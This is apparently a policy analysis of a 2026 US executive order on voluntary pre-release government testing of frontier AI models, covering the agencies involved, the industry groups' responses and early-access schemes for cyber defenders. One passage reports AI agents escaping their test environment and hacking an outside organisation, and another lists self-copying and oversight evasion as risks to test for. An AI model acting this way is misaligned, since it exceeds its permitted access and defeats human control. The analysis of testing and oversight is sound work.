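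The distinction affects how long ordinary customers wait. They would normally get a covered model only after the trusted partners had used it, and the order sets no limit on that stage. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected partners on April 7, and access was still restricted when Trump signed the order 56 days later. If a full 30-day government review had come first, the public would have waited at least 86 days, though a developer may offer less than the 30-day maximum.

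The order does not specify what happens if a developer plans no partner stage, or whether a foreign government's testing institute counts as a trusted partner. It also contains no procedure for handling a model that officials find dangerous. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported before the signing that the White House would postpone that question.

#### What the licensing clause rules out

Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause is narrower: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An official therefore cannot cite the section on frontier models as authority to demand a licence. But the clause leaves in place agencies' powers under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves them.

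The clause also does not bind Congress or a future president, who could revoke the order as Trump revoked Biden's. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under the clause if an agency ignored it.

CSIS doubted that the order would change developers' behaviour much, since five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasised the "significant institutional architecture" that the order creates. These assessments are compatible, because the order gave developers few new tasks but gave the government a threshold, a procedure and a group of responsible agencies. A later administration could add duties to this framework.

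### How the associations responded

Five associations responded with short statements. All were at least polite about the order, but they chose different parts of it to praise.

| Association | What it praised | What it left out | What it wanted or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | The "voluntary and phased approach" and first access for cyber defenders | The licensing clause and the protection of developers' secrets | Similar voluntary partnerships with governments abroad |
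| CCIA | The voluntary framework and its safeguards for confidential information | Trusted partners | Regulation that "preserves flexibility" |
| TechNet | Collaboration between government and industry | The word "voluntary" and any concern about the order | Further work with the administration |
| Business Roundtable | Protection of critical infrastructure and consultation with business | The word "voluntary" | Continued consultation with a broad range of industries |
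| ACT | The departure from proposals for mandatory review | Any benefit from giving trusted partners early access | A single federal law, and a system that stays voluntary in practice |

The choices mostly fit the interests of the associations' members. Software and security companies have much to gain from early access, and Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), began her statement with that access in *BSA Welcomes EO's Structure and Transparency for Frontier AI Security* (2026). CCIA was the only one of the five to mention confidentiality, which matters most to companies with a model to protect. Business Roundtable, whose members include many customers of AI companies, named financial, communications and power systems as systems to protect. It also thanked the administration for engaging with businesses while developing the order, so at least some companies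 were consulted before June 2.

TechNet's statement omits the word "voluntary", but this is weak evidence that its members would accept mandatory review, because the statement is only three sentences long and praises "close partnership". BSA's description of the process as "transparent" is questionable. Participants may learn how the process works, but the benchmarking is classified and the public cannot check where the threshold lies.

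ACT was the most guarded, saying only that the order "tries to prevent" voluntary review from becoming mandatory and that it hoped the framework would remain voluntary. NetChoice supported the Trump administration's aims but had a similar worry. According to Privacy Daily's *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (2026), it feared that the order's "powers and vagueness" and the precedent it set could be misused. MLex's *NetChoice warns future presidents could distort Trump cyber AI order* (2026) quotes its concern that future administrations "won't honor his vision". This concern has some basis because the licensing clause is limited.

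None of the five mentioned the 30-day period or the NSA, although the industry and the government had bargained over the length of the review. Companies may have preferred to negotiate such details themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the White House about the order, according to KRDO's CNN report.

### The argument over mandatory pre-approval

The case against mandatory pre-approval has four main premises: it would delay useful models, government agencies lack the expertise to do it well, China would benefit, and small firms would bear a disproportionate burden. The two May letters address some of these better than others. Carson recommended compulsory reporting, conditions on federal contracts and, later, an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties. The Humans First signatories made a simpler demand for government approval, arguing that AI systems able to help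 design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserve "the same seriousness and care" as nuclear systems and aviation.

#### Delay

Delaying a release costs the developer income and keeps a better tool from users. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but accepted that a 90-day period was "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They added that a developer that takes part will release its model later than one that does not. This second point is an argument for a compulsory rule, which would delay rivals equally.

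The Humans First comparison implies that some delay is acceptable for the sake of safety, as it is for a new aircraft. But an aircraft remains useful for decades, much longer than an AI model. Carson's letter sets no time limit, so a developer could not tell from it how long approval would take. The objection to delay is strong against an open-ended review and much weaker against one with a firm deadline. It is weakest for a model that can find serious flaws in common software, because the delay gives defenders time to fix them.

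#### Expertise

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If models arrived at that rate, evenly spaced, and each review took 90 days, officials would be reviewing six at a time. With 30-day reviews, they would be reviewing two at a time, but testers would have less time to find problems in each model.

Carson proposed using people who already have the skills. He recommended CAISI for its staff and its record of evaluations, the Energy Department's national laboratories for cybersecurity, and independent and academic researchers alongside experts from the companies. He wanted Congress to eventually create a dedicated agency. Relying on existing experts is reasonable for testing, which CAISI has done many times. Approval is harder, because an agency must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Carson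 asked NIST and CAISI to develop benchmarks but did not propose a passing mark.

Even officials with enough expertise could misuse the power to approve models. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful purpose". An agency in such a dispute might be tempted to delay the company's next model. Carson anticipated this problem and proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a legal or contract dispute with the developer, and that the government publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous material. He also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have authority to check the system.

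A voluntary system reduces this danger but does not remove it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials who help choose trusted partners under a classified threshold can "pick winners and losers".

#### Competition with China

Trump said he cancelled the May signing because of China, and Sacks reportedly made the same argument to him. Earlier that month, Sacks had predicted on Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within "six months or so". On that estimate, a 90-day review would use half of the American lead in releasing such a model, and a 30-day review about a sixth.

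The loss would probably be smaller, because a review delays release without stopping the developer from training its next model. Officials and trusted partners can also use the current model in the meantime. Sacks's prediction also strengthens the case for early testing, since defenders need to repair flaws before Chinese models can find them. It gives less support to mandatory approval, because a US agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

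Neither letter deals with this last point. Carson wrote that guardrails could keep American AI development "the most innovative in the world" but gave no argument about China in particular. The Humans First signatories responded more to the politics of the objection than to its substance, writing that "America First" includes American security and "the protection of our people".

#### Small firms

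To address the claim that review would burden small firms, Carson suggested covering only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Companies under common ownership would count together, so that a large developer could not avoid review by splitting into smaller companies.

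Almost no start-up that builds on another company's model would meet either test, so Reed's objection to FDA-style review would depend on the review's indirect effects. Carson's thresholds would exempt a developer that produced a dangerous model cheaply, whereas the June order's capability test could cover the model if the developer volunteered. Carson preferred to judge developers by their spending because the tools and computing power around a model also affect what it can do, and because a threshold based on the model alone might soon be obsolete.

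#### What voluntary review can achieve

The main weakness of voluntary review is that the developer with the most dangerous model may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the possible gaps in the June order, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. Carson also wanted officials to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers, and to consider others, such as models that copy themselves or evade human oversight.

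Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* makes the more basic criticism that a secret NSA review before a model's commercial release informs the agency about its capabilities without informing the public or establishing that the model is safe. That is a fair description of what the order leaves out, but early access can still help defenders, and the idea had support in both parties. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed testing "on a collaborative basis" and the NSA's part in it, Privacy Daily reported.

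Voluntary review also gives developers less reason to withhold information from testers, an advantage that neither letter mentions. Developers have so far chosen to show testers a great deal, including models without safeguards. A company that feared losing permission to release its model would have a reason to disclose less. Officials could compel disclosure by law, but they would first have to know what to ask for. It is uncertain how much compulsion would reduce cooperation, and this matters a great deal to the choice between the two systems.

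Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft on different grounds. Without a settled process, they argued, officials would seek access to models through private channels and on changing terms. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure might then impose something much harsher. On this view, companies that oppose even a modest voluntary process increase their risk of strict regulation later.

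### Whether voluntary review can become compulsory in practice

ACT warned that review could become a "de facto gatekeeping process" even if no law required it. This would happen if developers that declined review lost opportunities such as government contracts. ACT said participation might become expected among leading developers, in critical infrastructure, in federal procurement and in access to trusted partners.

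Procurement is the most direct route. The June order does not make participation a condition of federal contracts, but Carson's letter had recommended that developers complete an evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release" before they could win such contracts. Axios had also reported in early May that the White House cyber office was developing a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials would need some form of testing to confirm that, though not necessarily the review in the June order.

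A contract condition is weaker than a ban because the developer can still sell to everyone else. Its strength depends on how much government business is worth to the developer. It would be much stronger if state governments, banks and utilities adopted the same condition.

Developers can feel pressure to participate in voluntary review even when no written condition requires it. The law firm Taft advised developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation "may become an industry norm". Five major developers had testing agreements before Trump signed the order, so a competitor that refused would stand out. Those five also had commercial and safety reasons to cooperate, so their participation does not show that they felt coerced.

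The government's conduct after the signing gave developers another reason to take part. On June 12, before the voluntary system began operating, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as "an ad hoc system of company-specific interventions". A developer that has watched officials restrict a competitor may hesitate to decline their invitation, whatever the licensing clause provides. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which tests the models and had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

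ACT's warning is therefore well founded for frontier developers, although the strongest pressure came from powers outside the order. But a developer that feels obliged to submit a model for testing may not need permission to release it. Carson's proposed contract condition would have required both testing and permission. Start-ups have more to fear from larger competitors' early access, but they cannot easily judge that risk because many details of the August framework remained confidential, as Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

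## Which agency should test models, and with what methods

Voluntary review is secretive partly because the June order chose the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, to set the threshold for covered frontier models. Much of the industry would prefer CAISI as its main contact for testing and standards, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report.

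### Why industry prefers CAISI

CAISI's parent body, NIST, develops measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. CAISI cannot fine a developer or stop a release, so a developer takes less risk in showing it an unprotected model than in showing one to an agency that could punish the developer for the results. CAISI's staff also already knew the main companies and their models from earlier agreements.

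Associations mention only some of these advantages in public. The Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), who called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop guidance and benchmarks. He cited its expertise in assessing national security risks and noted that SIIA belongs to the NIST AI Consortium, through which outside organisations work with CAISI. Associations have no comparable role at the NSA. ITI's Mike Flynn told the Senate that CAISI was doing "critical work" on assessing frontier models and developing security standards. Neither man mentioned that CAISI cannot punish companies, although their associations' members have an obvious reason to value this.

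CAISI's weakness only partly protects developers, because its parent, the Commerce Department, has much stronger powers. The department administers export controls and used them against Anthropic in June 2026. A company that gives CAISI damaging information has to trust the office not to pass it on.

### The case for and against the NSA

The main argument for the NSA is its knowledge of hacking. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI to keep its role, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026). Secrecy is also useful because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn from a public threshold which abilities worry American officials.

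The same secrecy weakens the associations. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the NSA's criteria will not go through public notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and collects objections. The firm also expected that foreign developers might face trouble at home if they submitted a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. It was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, according to an Axios report cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw from a model may prefer to exploit it rather than report it to the software's maker. Anthropic had another reason for caution because it was in court with the Pentagon over the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

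Commerce officials argued that testing by intelligence agencies would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation and that other countries would see it as "weaponised", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce was defending its own office, but distrust abroad is a commercial risk for American companies. Flynn's warning that Europeans fear a "kill switch" reflects the same concern.

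Gold reported that CAISI and the NSA already work together. Some of her sources said CAISI was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. ITI avoided choosing between the agencies. Flynn called the June order "constructive" and presented a stronger CAISI as a way to build on it, so he could support CAISI without criticising the NSA.

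### How CAISI lost influence in 2026

CAISI's troubles began before the June order. In April the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job and replaced him with Chris Fall. In May CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, but the announcement disappeared from its website a few days later.

Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump planned to sign, while The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff received no explanation. Both could be true if the White House gave its reason only to senior officials. The agreements apparently remained in place, because the think tank CSIS still counted them in its analysis of the June order.

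The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies, according to Gold. Meanwhile, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The dispute, which people involved described to The Next Web as a "knife fight", also included a third group of officials who opposed almost any regulation.

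On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the June order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

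In a June 30 letter, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let CAISI publish again. He argued that publishing its findings helps outside researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He gave the example of CAISI's work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Fall resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI, Axios reported. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the office still had no permanent director.

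By October the White House planned to take direct control of part of CAISI's leadership. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the office when he told it to stop publishing. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Trump also put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force in October.

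In November, three months after the August deadline for designing the voluntary system, CAISI still had no permanent leader and had not resumed publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

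#### Staff and money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. Gold put CAISI's annual funding at less than $15 million and its staff at about 30.

The British AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI, though sources agree more closely on its budget than on its staff. SIIA said in February that the institute had ten times CAISI's funding and ten times its staff. The Associated Press put the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, but Gold reported only three times the staff.

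### Efforts to write CAISI into law

CAISI has no statute of its own, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice without asking Congress. A statute would give more certainty to developers that have spent time building a relationship with the office.

Industry support for a statute predates the Trump administration. In 2024 SIIA endorsed a Senate bill to formally establish the US AI Safety Institute. Lekas called it "a necessary step" towards American leadership on AI safety and security. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk, but it did not become law.

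Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it on February 26, 2026, as the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* includes endorsements from SIIA, BSA and TechNet. SIIA made the fullest case for CAISI, BSA welcomed "US-government-led AI evaluation standards", and TechNet's statement did not mention CAISI.

TechNet also endorsed the Act, in a package of nine bills on subjects from electricity grids to job training. Its description of the Act mentions a national AI strategy and federal coordination on standards but, again, not CAISI. It is hard to tell from TechNet's statements whether its members care which agency tests their models.

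ITI was more direct about CAISI and less specific about legislation. Flynn asked Congress to codify and fund the office but named neither a bill nor an amount. On export controls, he listed five bills to strengthen the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and supported a $215 million increase in its budget. That increase is more than 20 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The difference suggests that CAISI was a lower priority for ITI, or that its members had agreed only on the general idea.

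#### What the Senate bill would allow

The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require NIST to establish the center within 90 days. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Its functions would include:

- assessing AI systems with public information or information that companies volunteer
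- supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- developing and checking methods for measuring what AI systems can do
- examining safeguards against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- consulting a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least once a quarter.

NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a related programme in which developers could have their models tested. The programme could use classified facilities at the national laboratories, would prioritise dangers such as autonomous hacking, and would end after seven years.

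The bill would not let CAISI demand a model, set a compulsory standard or delay a release. Under one clause, NIST's director would gain no new enforcement authority. The testing programme would not require anyone to disclose any information, including trade secrets and confidential business information.

The bill's confidentiality rules are unusually favourable to companies. A company would decide which of its information was confidential, and only the company and CAISI could have access to that information. The public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. The access limit might also stop CAISI from passing a developer's information to the NSA, even though the June order depends on cooperation between agencies. NIST's director could publish aggregated information that does not identify its source. The bill does not specify whether CAISI's own test results would count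 as the company's confidential information. If they did, a developer could keep an embarrassing result private.

The Act also would not have prevented most of what happened to CAISI in 2026. It would make closing the office harder, but it would not protect CAISI's head from dismissal, stop the White House from directing the office's work, or require CAISI to publish its evaluation of any particular model.

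The bill's modest terms help explain its wide support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president later urged Trump to make evaluation a condition of federal contracts, endorsed it alongside BSA and TechNet. These groups disagree about whether developers should need permission to release a model, but all can support a competent testing office. Supporters of binding rules may see the bill as a first step, while companies may hope it will make such rules unnecessary. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, released principles for a broader AI safety law with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

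#### The House bill and the question of funding

The House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill to codify CAISI on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

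The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" for the duties the bill would give CAISI. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman supported more money but worried that the wrong figure could hurt the bill's chances later. Obernolte and the chairman therefore both favored more funding, as ITI had requested, but had not settled on an amount.

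### How industry supplies the methods

Any agency that tests models relies on methods that developers helped create. Companies share these methods mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2024, the Forum began publishing issue briefs on safety evaluations, including one on early best practices and another that classifies the tests a developer can run before deployment. In March 2025, it announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The agreement helps developers learn from each other's discoveries but does not oblige them to tell the government.

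In the same month, while the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI systems and in ways to manage their risks. It also supported "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts" and new testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

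In its submission, the Forum proposed complementary roles for civilian and security agencies. It recommended NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories for improving evaluation methods, and asked national security agencies to coordinate and share information. It also called for closer work with the British institute. But it did not name the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, perhaps to avoid tying its request to an office that the new Trump administration might close.

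The Forum's list of dangers affects what testers look for. The Forum said its work focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks, which mostly involve people misusing a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. Cyber tests can measure the skills such an escape requires, but not whether a model will use them without instructions. The developers had good reasons to begin with weapons and hacking, where the harm is easiest to define, but a government that simply adopted their list would still have missed the danger of models acting on their own.

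#### One method's path: detecting nuclear misuse

Nuclear safeguards are the best-documented example of a method moving between government and industry. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic could not easily do this alone because much of the information needed to recognize a dangerous nuclear question is secret.

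The two then built a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests and that the company had begun using it on real conversations with its model Claude.

In this case, the government supplied the initial knowledge, Anthropic turned it into a working tool, and the Forum's role was to spread it. Anthropic's promise to share the method through the Forum does not show that other developers adopted it or that CAISI used it in its own tests. But the collaboration produced a tool that neither the government nor Anthropic could easily have built alone, and no law compelled Anthropic to take part.

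### Whether a voluntary tester can be strict

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that CAISI needs developers' permission to test their models. A tester that asks hard questions, takes too long or publishes embarrassing results may not receive the next model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that voluntary systems may have similar trouble setting demanding requirements, because strict terms can discourage companies from joining.

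Mitch and colleagues' report for the research organisation RAND concerns how developers protect models from theft, not how governments test them, but the incentive is similar. The option in the report closest to CAISI's agreements combines self-regulation with cooperation between companies and the government. They rated it low on both expected security and likely compliance, but high on limiting the burden on companies, which is one reason industry might prefer it.

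CAISI's record is better than the objection implies. Anthropic continued to cooperate after CAISI's predecessor published the weaknesses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, and three more developers signed agreements in 2026. But that finding did Anthropic little harm, since other models had the same weaknesses.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them for its reports without the company's help and criticise them without risking future access. If CAISI were consistently harsher on such models than on equally insecure American ones, that would be evidence that its dependence on companies for access affects its findings. But its criticism of DeepSeek may reflect worse security in those models. A fair comparison would require running the same tests on both groups and publishing the results, and the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing.

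That decision also complicates the objection, because the clearest restriction on CAISI in 2026 came from officials above it, not from a developer withdrawing its cooperation. OpenAI had called for strengthening CAISI the week before the pause became public. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration is itself susceptible to outside interests, so industry pressure could still reach CAISI through the White House. But there is no public evidence that a developer or an association asked for the pause.

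#### Who has the necessary knowledge

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that only developers and intelligence agencies know enough to test frontier models well. This is convincing for some dangers, since developers know how they trained a model and can remove its safeguards for testers, while the government knows which nuclear details are secret. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government could properly measure whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. He called CAISI "essential" for such tests but said the government had not used it to its full potential.

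The reply is weaker for hacking, the only danger that the June order's threshold covers. The American testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on public challenges, and the British institute built its own simulated company network. Neither needed a developer or a spy agency to supply the whole test, but both needed time, money and skilled staff. CAISI has much less of these than its British counterpart.

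Even where developers have essential knowledge, the government doesn't have to rely on their goodwill to obtain it. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and set national standards. A car regulator can buy the cars it tests, and CAISI can buy access to a released model, but usually only with its safeguards in place. To examine an unreleased model or one without safeguards, CAISI needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access.

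A law would not fully solve the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft, yet it relies heavily on manufacturers' engineers for technical information. A House investigation after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. A regulator with the legal power to demand answers still needs staff who know enough to ask the right questions and recognise a bad answer.

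A larger budget and more experts would make CAISI stricter under either a voluntary or a compulsory system. CAISI would rely less on developers for tests and expertise, though it would still need them for access to unreleased models. The associations' request for funding therefore serves the public as well as their members.

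## Who should get new models first: the Business Software Alliance's plan

If testers find that a model is good at breaking into software, someone has to decide who may use it first. Phased release means giving the model to selected defenders first and everyone else later, so that defenders can fix vulnerabilities before attackers have the same tool.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one such repair. The company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to get past one of V8's internal barriers, and reported them to Google, which fixed them. An attacker who found the flaws first could have used them against people browsing the web.

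Any head start is likely to be short. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having them, if it does not already.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first users

Anthropic itself picked the first recipients of Mythos Preview. Its 11 partners in Project Glasswing were mostly large technology companies, such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, along with JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software.

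On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, including some from the power, water and health care industries, which had few members in the first group. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners on that basis is a reasonable way to ration access, but it leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected to need the most advanced tools. If that number were 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 participants would be one in a thousand.

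OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, vets users and makes its models refuse fewer requests from those it approves. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had signed up by April 16. Eight are banks or investment companies, and five were already Glasswing partners. None is a hospital, a utility or a community bank. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invited applications from teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, but small teams may struggle to show such a record.

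These choices affected competition between security companies, because a company with Mythos Preview might find flaws and build products that its rivals could not match. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By late June the US government was also deciding which American companies could have Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

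Both developers have since published rules for applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October, has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
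| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI relaxes the refusals of its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only for organisations with Red. In an internal OpenAI test in August, the specialised model available through Red completed 95 per cent of advanced security requests, compared with 2 per cent for the general model available through Blue.

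### BSA's proposal

BSA made its first proposal on June 1, the day before Trump signed the June order. In *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, BSA policy chief Aaron Cooper praised Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber but argued that "informal, case-by-case processes" would not scale. He wanted governments and companies to create one voluntary process for models substantially better than others at finding and exploiting flaws. The "most capable and impactful" defenders would receive these models first.

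On September 9, BSA published a fuller plan, *Cybersecurity Professionals First*. A voluntary partnership of governments, AI developers and the cybersecurity community would first decide which systems to cover. The plan would exclude most AI security tools because they only improve existing work. It would cover a system that went far beyond what was already available, for example by finding or exploiting flaws at scale without human help. It would stop covering that system "promptly" once equivalent or nearly equivalent ones became available.

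The partnership would follow four principles:

- **Structured:** it defines its processes, roles and criteria.
- **Transparent:** organisations can learn how to apply, how the partnership decides and why it refused them.
- **Globally aligned:** organisations based in "like-minded" countries can apply, and participating governments coordinate their approaches.
- **Predictable:** applicants know what to expect, including roughly how long the early phase will last.

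The plan then sets out 13 questions about each applicant, grouped into three tests.

| Test | Number of questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | 6 | Legal compliance, security standards, certifications, ties to "a country of concern", control over who uses the model, and clear ownership |
| Capability | 3 | Experience with advanced security tools, sufficient scale and resources, and a record of coordinating repairs with others |
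| Impact | 4 | A record of defensive work, protection of important systems, the number of people or organisations that rely on the applicant, and benefits to others |

The September plan improves on the June post, which had no criteria for choosing between applicants. It is also fairly restrained, since most products would remain outside the scheme and the exit rule would limit how long early recipients kept their advantage. The accompanying press release from BSA (2026) is stricter in one respect, as it requires recipients to be "established actors in defensive cybersecurity", whereas the plan treats an applicant's record as one factor among several.

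### What the plan leaves unsettled

The plan leaves most decisions to "the partnership" without specifying who would vote in it. If security companies took part, they might rule on their competitors' applications, and the plan has no rule on conflicts of interest. BSA also does not explain what happens if a developer disagrees with a decision, though the developer could presumably ignore the decision because the scheme is voluntary. Under the June order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, and BSA does not explain how its partnership would fit into that arrangement.

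Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could choose recipients independently only if its rules kept companies that hope to be chosen out of the decision.

BSA does not assign weights to its 13 questions. It rejects a "purely quantitative formula" in favour of considering all the circumstances. This approach is sensible for unusual cases, but applicants cannot tell whether a great strength in one area would make up for a weakness in another, or whether any single answer, such as a business tie to a country of concern, would disqualify them.

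The early phase has no maximum length. The partnership would have to announce an "expected duration", but nothing would happen if the phase ran longer. The exit rule is also ambiguous about what "available" means. Suppose three developers in the scheme have equally capable models. If "available" means to the public, none of the three models would make the others eligible to leave, so all of them could remain restricted until a developer outside the scheme caught up. If "available" includes models that only selected defenders can use, all three could leave at once, even though attackers still had nothing comparable.

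Developers can also release only some of a model's abilities. In June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class that blocked some high-risk security requests. BSA's plan does not discuss whether releasing a restricted version like this would end the early phase for the full model.

An applicant that the partnership turned down would receive "a clear explanation" but would have no right of appeal. BSA also sets no deadline for decisions. Anthropic's later rules are more specific, letting applicants try again after seven days and setting target times for two of the three tiers. But applicants still cannot complain to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A joint scheme could improve on this by having someone other than the original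 decision-maker hear appeals.

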